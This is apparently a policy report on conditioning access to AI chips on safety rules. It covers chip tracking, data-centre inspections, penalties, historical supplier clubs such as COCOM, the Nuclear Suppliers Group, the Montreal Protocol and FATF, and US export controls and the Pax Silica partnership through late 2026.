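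Nvidia is introducing its own checks without waiting for a treaty. On 30 November 2026 it said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, known as neoclouds, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software combines signal delay with server data and already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also plans physical checks on site, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). It has given no start date for the software requirement. Nvidia would be checking on its own customers, whereas CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

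### What a chip is used for

A chip can be in a permitted location and still be used for something the club forbids. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or helping to train a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, compare a random sample with the registry and check how the machines are connected. Between visits, cameras could show whether anyone removes chips. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if governments agreed to let inspectors in, and nuclear treaties offer a precedent for such close monitoring. But inspections take a lot of labour, and looking at a chip doesn't reveal what it has computed. Electricity use shows that a data centre is busy, but not whether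 it is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

To verify a claim about training, inspectors would need an account of how the data centre used its computing time. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. If the 10,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur are H100s, they provide 28.8 million chip-hours in four months, just enough for one such run. If inspectors confirm that half of those hours went to other work, the remaining 14.4 million could supply only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so this data centre can't have completed the run alone in that time.

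A lower limit requires inspectors to account for much more of the chips' time. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size takes only about 280,000 chip-hours. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for 99% of the data centre's chip-hours over the same four months. They would also have to add up the unexplained hours at other sites, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several data centres.

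A data centre's own logs aren't enough to show compliance. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. The inspectors would need the code, the data and copies of the model saved at different points in training, all of which a company or government may want to keep secret. The rerun would therefore need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

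Software may also be able to recognise training from patterns in power use, network traffic and processor activity. In one experiment that Ansari cites, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the researchers had not tested it against anyone trying to hide the training. Some chips can already run a program in a protected area and issue a signed statement about it. As of Ansari's April 2026 review, this did not work for jobs spread over many processors, such as frontier training, which uses hundreds or thousands at once.

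Scher and Thiergart are still fairly hopeful, because access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. If governments let inspectors in and protect whistleblowers, a club could check much of their compliance before secure chips exist.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates 20 methods for governing AI through hardware. Some appear in more than one category because a simple version is ready sooner than a secure one.

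| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Export controls, data-centre inspections, analysis of trade data, cloud billing records, suspension of cloud accounts |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, software location checks, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant location checks, secure counting of operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
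| Speculative | Only a concept | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments approve it |

Ansari finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are mostly the least ready, with inspection the main exception. Secure counting on the chip might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari estimates that chipmaking could become less concentrated between about 2032 and 2036, after which supplier states might no longer be able to insist on such features. The readiness ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret or commercial projects may be further along.

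### Rented computing power

Rules on chip sales don't cover rentals, because the chips stay with their owner. A developer in an uncertified country could rent the 10,000 processors near Kuala Lumpur over the internet. The registry, location check and inspections would not detect this, because every chip would still be where it was registered.

The American rule of November 2026 covers some of these rentals by making a chip's export licence depend on the data centre's customers. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres that operate as one system. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. A safety club would also need to know what those customers do with the chips.

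Cloud companies could check customers much as banks do to prevent money laundering, verifying who the customer is, who owns it and why it wants so much computing power. They could also count the chip-hours each customer uses and alert a regulator as the total approaches a threshold, without reading the customer's code or data. These checks would identify who is behind a large training run, but each provider sees only its own part of a customer's work, so providers would have to share information.

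The club can also withdraw rented access more easily than chips a buyer already holds, and Gomes suggests subsidised, monitored clouds as one alternative to a flat refusal. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining limits on training compute, controls on the use of finished models and checks on cloud customers, since evading all three is harder than evading one. It adds that this works only if countries coordinate, because otherwise gaps open between their national systems.

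### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, location checks were close to becoming law in early December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters build security mechanisms into advanced AI chips. The original bill would also have made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to include the act in the annual defence bill with two other export-control measures, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

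Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on 3 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defence bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the bill, although it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The act might not lead to signal-delay checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: inspections, statements by companies, or location signals from the chip. The version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among them and gives it up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects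 that the text mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require random ones. The objection is sound, because an inspection reveals less if the company knows when it will happen.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia's announcement in November weakens the association's objection, at least for simple software checks.

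The act is meant to keep chips from reaching China and sets no AI safety rules for buyers.

### Penalties in steps

Like Gomes, a club of chip suppliers could raise its penalties in steps when a buyer breaks the rules:

1. Inspectors visit more often and set a deadline for fixing the problem.
2. Suppliers pause new shipments.
3. Suppliers stop providing spare parts, repairs and software updates.
4. Cloud companies in member countries suspend access to their computers.

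Pausing shipments is an early penalty because it doesn't disrupt systems already running and is easy to reverse. A three-month pause would still cut a country's share of the world's compute from 10% to about 8% if the total grows 2.5-fold a year. Cutting off support or cloud access does more immediate damage, including to hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with the violation.

The November rule contains a mild version of this approach. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", in wording that Morrison Foerster quotes. They would keep the chips they have, but their future purchases could be restricted.

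A threat to cut off all chips at once might be less believable than a threat of a short pause, even if it sounds stronger. Suppose suppliers sell a country $8 billion worth of chips a year and would give up $3 billion to make it readmit inspectors. A three-month pause costs them $2 billion in sales, so they might well carry it out. Cutting the country off for a year costs them $8 billion, so the country may reasonably expect them to back down. The suppliers would lose less if other customers were waiting for the same chips. But a total cut-off also leaves the club with little else to threaten, and it may frighten other importers into looking for different suppliers.

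Gradual penalties are too slow for some emergencies. If a developer is halfway through a dangerous training run, stopping next month's chip shipment won't interrupt the run. The club would need an exception that let cloud providers suspend access immediately, but this would work only if the developer was renting its chips from a provider in a member country.

For chips in the buyer's own data centre, engineers have proposed licences that an authority must periodically renew. If a licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. Ansari considers the main objection political, because such licences would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over other countries' infrastructure. The IAEA, by comparison, can't remotely switch off a nuclear power station. Several governments could share the decision to renew a licence, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

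For penalties to work, buyers must also believe that suppliers will restore access once they comply. Chatham House calls recent American policy erratic because President Trump abandoned his predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule and relaxed controls on some advanced chips while Congress was trying to tighten them. It concludes that even countries aligned with the United States should be wary of relying on AI infrastructure they don't control. A buyer that expects the conditions to change again has less reason to meet the current ones.

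## How did earlier supplier clubs fare?

Governments have run at least four clubs in which a small group withheld something valuable from outsiders. The Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Financial Action Task Force on money laundering got almost every country to adopt their rules, at least formally. CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, may have slowed the Soviet Union, but nobody knows by how much. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main rule.

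| Club | Members | What outsiders could lose | How a country got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1950–1994 | Seven Western states at first, 17 at the end | Technology with military uses | Sales of embargoed goods to communist states needed an exception each time |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | Seven at first, 48 by 2017 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | Since 1992, by letting inspectors check all its nuclear activities |
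| Montreal Protocol, since 1987 | About two dozen states at first, now every UN member | Trade in ozone-destroying chemicals and products containing them | By joining, or by showing that it met the same limits |
| Financial Action Task Force, since 1989 | The G7 and a few others at first, now about 40 | Easy dealings with foreign banks | By passing and applying the required laws |

### COCOM and the Soviet bloc

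The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) met in Paris to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Its members drew up lists of goods to embargo, limit or monitor, and every decision had to be unanimous. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), doubted that the founders had ever put their agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to obey COCOM's decisions, and it had no power to punish members that ignored them.

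American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under a later American law, any country that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc risked losing its aid. Washington never carried out this threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, so the threat had lost much of its force.

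A COCOM member that wanted to sell an embargoed item could request an exception, which any other member could veto. Vetoes were rare. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, members considered 1,380 requests in 1974 and rejected 12. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Yet American exporters received about half of the exceptions granted between 1971 and 1975, partly because they led the world in computers. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored COCOM altogether.

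The most notorious breach of COCOM's rules began in 1981. Toshiba Machine of Japan sold a Soviet buyer four huge milling machines for $17.4 million, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled them. COCOM banned the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. These had nine, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that they had two, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The Soviet navy used the machines to make smoother propellers, which made its submarines quieter and harder to track.

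Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, reconsidered after learning that French companies were already selling similar equipment. Norwegian police later found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. By one account, the Toshiba sale came to light only because an employee of a Japanese trading company tried to blackmail his colleagues and then contacted COCOM.

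Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Merton points out in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that one widely used figure, $30 billion, rested mainly on the exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet.

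Members also disagreed about what the controls were for. Most accepted a ban on technology with clear military uses, but the United States sometimes restricted trade to punish Soviet conduct in general. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the American order and honour their contracts.

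Researchers disagree about how much the embargo slowed the Soviet Union. Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. In a 1986 report, the CIA put the gap in semiconductors at eight or nine years, but considered export controls only "possibly" a cause and mainly blamed Soviet management, according to Merton. Soviet industry often failed to use the technology it obtained. Years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying their drawings by hand.

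COCOM set no conditions that the Soviet Union could meet to regain normal access. In this it resembled today's American controls on China more than a safety club. It began to offer better terms for changed behaviour only near its end. In 1990 its members agreed on limited special treatment for Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, and on wider access later for countries that posed less of a threat and protected the technology they imported. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) proposed going further by approving most sales if the buyer accepted verifiable limits on how it used the goods. COCOM closed in March 1994, so nobody found out whether this would have worked.

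### The looser Wassenaar Arrangement

COCOM's members agreed on a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in December 1995. It has 42 participants, including Russia, and names no target country. Participants keep a common list of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself whether to allow the sale of anything on it, including ASML's most advanced lithography machines.

All members of the Wassenaar Arrangement must agree to changes to its control list, and adding a technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. Russia has used this rule to block additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In response, a growing number of states and the EU adopted the blocked controls on their own in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. This lets them keep up with new technology, but their controls may differ,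 and buyers can look for the country with the weakest ones.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, using technology that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They soon agreed on a list of items they would export only if the IAEA could inspect how the buyer used them.

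The nuclear suppliers could not agree on whether to require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of a buyer's entire nuclear programme and not just its imports. Without that rule, a country could run an imported reactor under inspection and build a bomb at another site. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reconstructs the dispute from British government archives. In 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers wanted the rule and two more would accept it if France did. France refused, partly because it didn't want a nuclear version of COCOM, the Western export-control committee. The group published weaker guidelines in 1978 and did not meet again until 1991.

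Pakistan benefited from the gap. In 1976 British officials learned that it might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with many ordinary uses that can also power the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. The group had no controls on such dual-use goods and soon stopped meeting, so Britain had to approach other manufacturing countries one by one. Coordinating controls on particular items took several years, by which time Pakistan had working centrifuges.

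The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme brought the suppliers back together. France had also decided to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which removed the main obstacle. In 1992 the group made full-scope safeguards a condition for significant new nuclear exports to countries the treaty doesn't recognise as nuclear-weapon states. It also added controls on dual-use goods. Stewart argues that the group became a fully working institution only then, 17 years after its first meetings.

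But the Nuclear Suppliers Group couldn't make a large supplier obey its rules. In January 2001, Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India, citing a safety exception, although 32 of the group's 34 members had said this would break Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

The United States then wanted an exception of its own. In 2005 it announced plans for nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not allow inspection of its military sites. The United States put diplomatic pressure on reluctant members, and in September 2008 all 45 agreed to exempt India. Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*, lists conditions that members had reportedly considered: India signing the treaty banning nuclear tests, ending its production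 of material for bombs, or losing its supplies if it tested again. The decision included none of these and referred instead to commitments India had already made, such as continuing its pause in testing and separating its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones so that the IAEA could inspect the civilian ones.

India gave up something to regain access, but it kept its weapons and didn't have to open its whole programme. A commercial and strategic partnership with India mattered more to Washington than the rule.

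The exemption made it harder to hold other suppliers to the rule. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) describes how China then expanded its nuclear trade with Pakistan. China said an old agreement covered two new reactors, but gave the group no evidence of an earlier contract. The United States objected, but the sales went ahead. In 2016 China also blocked an American push to admit India.

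During the Cold War, by contrast, Washington and Moscow mostly kept their rivalry out of the group. Both feared the spread of nuclear weapons, including to their own allies, and they shared intelligence on South Africa's weapons programme. This is an encouraging precedent for American and Chinese cooperation on AI, but the superpowers were limiting the spread of a weapon they both already had, whereas an AI agreement would also have to restrain the United States and China themselves.

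### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol first targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. In the original 1987 text, richer countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, while poorer countries got ten extra years. Later amendments turned the cuts into a complete phase-out and added more chemicals.

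Members agreed to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990 and to stop selling to them from 1993. They also planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that hadn't joined could still trade if it showed it was meeting the same limits. These measures kept factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, and they made staying out more costly with each new member.

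China and India refused to join without funding. In 1990 the richer members created a fund to help poorer ones switch to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives much of the credit to the trade measures. Once most large markets had joined, a country that stayed out would lose sales and have trouble buying the chemicals, so the threat worked and members seldom had to carry it out. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, is a common example.

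Other economists think the treaty required little that countries wouldn't have done anyway. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many had already cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the limits took effect. The leading countries also had strong reasons to act alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs, even if no other country did, would cost the United States about $21 billion and give it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell at a profit.

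The explanations probably apply to different countries. The health benefits and the availability of substitutes mostly explain American leadership, while trade mattered more to exporters such as South Korea. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after they were promised money. The trade measures could also succeed more easily than a chip embargo could, because a country could replace its CFCs without giving up refrigeration.

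Compliance has been high but not perfect. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since about 2012, and later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The scientists could measure the chemical in the air, so they didn't need access to a factory.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the FATF took on terrorist financing in 2001. Its standards are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. Teams of experts from other governments review each country's laws and how well it applies them. The FATF gives a country with serious gaps time to fix them, and puts it on a public list if it fails.

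Members may then tell their banks to check transactions with that country more closely, and in the worst cases they restrict business with it. Banks often go further on their own, because extra checks cost money and a mistake can bring a large fine. Foreign banks may charge a listed country more, delay its payments or close its accounts.

Many countries have changed their laws after the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) named them. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and it had removed them all by October 2006. By October 2018 it had named 68 countries under a newer procedure and judged that 55 of them, about 80%, had made the necessary reforms.

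These figures don't prove that the listing caused the reforms, since some countries might have changed their laws anyway. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) compares when listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime. It finds that listing significantly increased the number that did so, and that pressure from banks was an important reason.

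Evidence on the financial cost of being listed is mixed. Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimates that a listed country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP. But an earlier study of tax havens by Robert Kudrle found that listing had no consistent effect on their banking business. Governments may have acted partly because they feared losses that didn't always occur.

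A new law doesn't necessarily change what companies do. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for others. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper proof of identity. Firms in tax havens, which had faced years of pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

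Outsiders have complained about such double standards since the first lists, which covered only non-members. Small states say they bear the burden of rules they had little part in writing. Pakistan, which was on the list from 2018 to 2022, accused India of using the FATF against it. In 2021 India's foreign minister said publicly that his government's efforts had helped keep Pakistan on the list.

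### When these clubs changed behaviour

The clubs had most influence over countries that could meet their demands without great sacrifice. Most governments could manage to switch to new chemicals or pass a banking law, especially with help. But full inspection would have threatened the weapons programmes of India, Pakistan and Israel, and decades of refused nuclear trade did not make them accept it. A chip club would probably likewise have more influence over ordinary importers than over China.

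For a supplier club to work, outsiders must also have nowhere else to buy. By Belfield's count of manufacturers, chips meet this condition better than nuclear goods do, but the advantage can fade. By the late 1980s newly industrialised countries were making goods on COCOM's lists, and the National Academies found that COCOM offered these countries no common reward for cooperating and no real penalty for refusing. Lind and Mastanduno also consider China far better than the Soviet Union at learning from foreign technology.

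The successful clubs could observe much of what they regulated. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and FATF reviewers can read a country's laws, although they have more trouble finding out what its companies do. A chip club would resemble the FATF in this respect, because checking how buyers use their chips is harder than checking their laws.

Clubs also work better when members lose little business by enforcing the rules. Banks can drop a small, risky country and barely notice the loss. COCOM's members did at most 10% of their trade with the Soviet bloc, according to Lind and Mastanduno, and still quarrelled over it. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so a club that refused it chips would risk much more.

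Finally, the leading members have to accept limits on their own exceptions. This would be harder with chips than it was with nuclear goods because, as O'Keefe notes, chips have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium. Almost every buyer could give a good reason for wanting them, and a club as lenient as COCOM was in 1974 would reject fewer than one request in a hundred.

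## What have chip-supplying states actually built?

By December 2026 the supplier states had national export controls aimed mainly at China, and a loose American-led partnership called Pax Silica. Access to chips has depended on where a buyer is based, how closely its government works with Washington and, increasingly, what it can invest. Neither the controls nor the partnership makes access depend on AI safety, but several of the mechanisms a safety club would need have existed at some point, at least on paper.

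### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The first version covered a processor only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with a slower link of 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it legally in China. A year later the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the link-speed test with limits based on a chip's total performance and its performance relative to its size, which brought the A800 under the restrictions.

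The United States could control AI chips almost alone, since American companies design most of them. Controlling chipmaking equipment was harder. When the American suppliers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA immediately lost Chinese business, Tokyo Electron and ASML were free to pick some of it up. Each supplier would have preferred to keep selling while the others held back. The United States restricted its own companies first, then pressed Japan and the Netherlands to follow. Japanese and Dutch officials agreed to do so in January 2023, but no government published the terms.

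Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, and on 1 September 2023 it began requiring licences for the company's better deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the October 2022 US controls as coordinated with both countries, which overstates the coordination, since Japan took nine months to act and the Netherlands eleven. Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up on foreign machines.

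The American, Japanese and Dutch rules never fully matched. The American rules required US citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands had no equivalent, so a Japanese engineer could still service a machine that an American colleague could not work on without a licence. Neither country's rules named China as the target, although everybody understood that it was. Washington also exempted the large memory factories that South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix owned in China, first for a year and then for longer.

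It was a real achievement of collective action for three governments to accept commercial losses for a common purpose without a treaty or secretariat. But access to chips did not depend on a developer's safety practices. A Chinese developer with excellent practices got no more chips than a careless one, and a careless developer in Canada lost no access. The arrangement also had no list of conditions that an outside government could meet to join.

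### The Chip 4 talks

During the same period, Washington tried to bring the main East Asian suppliers into one group. In 2022 it proposed what the press called "Chip 4", made up of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The proposed membership looked strong, although it did not include the Netherlands.

South Korea hesitated over Chip 4 because China (with Hong Kong) was buying well over half of its chip exports, and Beijing objected to any official grouping that included Taiwan. Senior officials first met by video in February 2023 and mostly discussed how to warn one another of supply disruptions. Safety rules and conditions for outside buyers were not on the agenda, and the talks led to no binding agreement. The Elcano Royal Institute treats Chip 4 as part of a network of bilateral and small-group deals that Washington was building anyway, which seems about right.

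### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. Earlier controls were meant to keep chips from reaching China, but this rule set terms for nearly every country.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost no limits |
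| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Singapore, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Licences, with a cap for each country |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Refusal in nearly all cases |

The basic cap for each Tier 2 country was 790 million units of BIS's performance score through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 of them. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year, didn't count towards the cap.

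There were two ways to get more than the basic allowance, and the first was for companies to apply for a special status. A firm based in a Tier 2 country could apply for trusted status and buy up to 320,000 H100s over two years. A firm based in Tier 1 could apply for a different status, which let it put up to a quarter of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, but no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. American firms also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. So an American cloud company with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 in India, which is more than India's basic allowance. Critics pointed out that the arrangement favoured American cloud companies over local ones.

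The second way was for a Tier 2 government to sign an agreement with Washington that brought its policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy into line with American ones. This would double the country's cap to about 100,000 chips. Of all the steps in this record, this came closest to the bargain that O'Keefe and Belfield have in mind, since a government could get more chips by changing its conduct. The published terms did not include safety testing, though an agreement of this kind could have.

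The conditions for trusted companies concerned theft and diversion. Companies had to meet high standards of cyber and physical security at their data centres, vet staff, account for their chips and avoid relying on Tier 3 suppliers. The rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These requirements would have made it harder for a foreign intelligence service to steal a dangerous model, but they didn't require anyone to find out whether a model was dangerous. BIS did worry about misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but it tried to keep capable models out of the wrong hands and left developers to decide how to test them.

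Sorting countries into tiers caused problems of its own. Ten EU members were in Tier 1 and the other seventeen in Tier 2, which divided the EU's single market. According to the Atlantic Council, India, Singapore and the UAE resented the idea of having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule burdened American companies and offended countries in the second tier.

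Washington then bargained with large buyers one by one. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Both countries had already promised large investments in the United States.

Early in 2026 the department drafted another worldwide rule, this time with tiers based on the size of the order. Small purchases would have gone through a simple review. For the very largest, according to press reports that March, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI. The department did not adopt the rule, but the draft shows that officials thought they could get investment in return for chips, in addition to the security promises they had sought before.

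### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, ranges from mines and power stations through semiconductors and data centres to AI models. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, has called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

Seven governments signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in Washington on 12 December: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Elcano Royal Institute also counts the Netherlands and the UAE as founders, but neither is among the signatories in the official text that Australia's Department of Industry (2025) published as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), calls the document "non-binding",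 and the wording is consistent with that, since the signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". Without naming China, they say they want to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, respond to dumping and overcapacity, screen investments and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control".

The governments say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. A safety club would attach its conditions to this commitment, but the declaration does not define a trusted partner or set out how one gains or loses that status. The word "safety" does not appear in it, and the closest phrase is "trustworthy systems", in a passage on security and prosperity.

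Qatar, the UAE and India also joined Pax Silica early in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule had put India in Tier 2, where it needed licences for advanced chips, and calls the Pax Silica offer a reversal of American policy. India signed in February 2026 at the AI summit it hosted, thirteen months after the rule came out. How India regulates AI doesn't seem to have influenced either its Tier 2 placement or the offer to join.

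Also in February, Washington offered its partners faster access to AI hardware. The Atlantic Council describes "concierge" services to help signatories buy American AI products. These services are a small club good because they benefit members, but they give nobody a right to chips. Foreign companies also appear to be ineligible to join the consortia that sell packages of hardware and software under a related American export programme, which the Atlantic Council thinks makes the programme less attractive to partners.

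Pax Silica expanded most at its second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a way to strengthen supply chains and support Europe's technological sovereignty. Germany and the Netherlands also signed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The Dutch signature mattered most for the chip supply chain. The Netherlands had attended the first summit without signing and had since turned down several American requests.

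### Who belongs

Counts of the membership vary because two documents were open for signature in June. In *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the American think tank ITIF, Kertai (2026) counts 25 parties that had signed the Pax Silica Declaration by August 2026 and 35 that had signed a separate statement on "AI opportunity". The first figure matches Bean's count of 24 countries plus the EU in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an assessment from the think tank ORF America. Bahrain signed only the statement, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

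Taiwan takes part but hasn't signed, despite TSMC's importance. Its deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, attended the June summit. Helberg had said in December that Washington didn't want to duplicate its existing economic talks with Taipei, and asked for room "to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis", Focus Taiwan reported. Canada was a guest at the first summit, and Bean records criticism that the group still leaves out Canada and Mexico.

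On 15 November 2026, a smaller group went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a "Founders Retreat". The group consisted of the seven original signatories and the three early joiners. A photo caption in Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists all ten, and the Netherlands, Germany and the EU are not among them.

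| Supplier | Main strength in the chip supply chain | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software, equipment | December 2025 | Signed |
| Japan | Wafers, chemicals, equipment | December 2025 | Signed |
| South Korea | Memory | December 2025 | Signed |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | June 2026 | Not signed |
| Germany | Mirrors for EUV machines | June 2026 | Not signed |
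| Taiwan | Fabrication and advanced packaging | Takes part without signing | Not signed |

The inner group lacks the Netherlands and Taiwan, the two places with the tightest chokepoints. It includes Qatar and the UAE, which bring energy and capital. This membership makes sense if the aim is to build data centres and finance mines, but it would be odd for a group that mainly decided who may buy AI chips. However, a core of ten is easier to manage than one of twenty-five, and the others could perhaps sign later.

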